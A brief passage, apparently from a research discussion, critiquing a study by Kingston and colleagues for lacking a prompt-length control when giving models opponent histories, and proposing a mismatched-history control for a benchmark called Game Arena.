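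Kingston and colleagues acknowledge that the change in play may have come from the length of the prompt rather than the content of the history, and they did not run a control with irrelevant text of equal length. A similar control would help in Game Arena, such as giving a model the history of a different opponent. A model that relies on reading its opponent should then win less.
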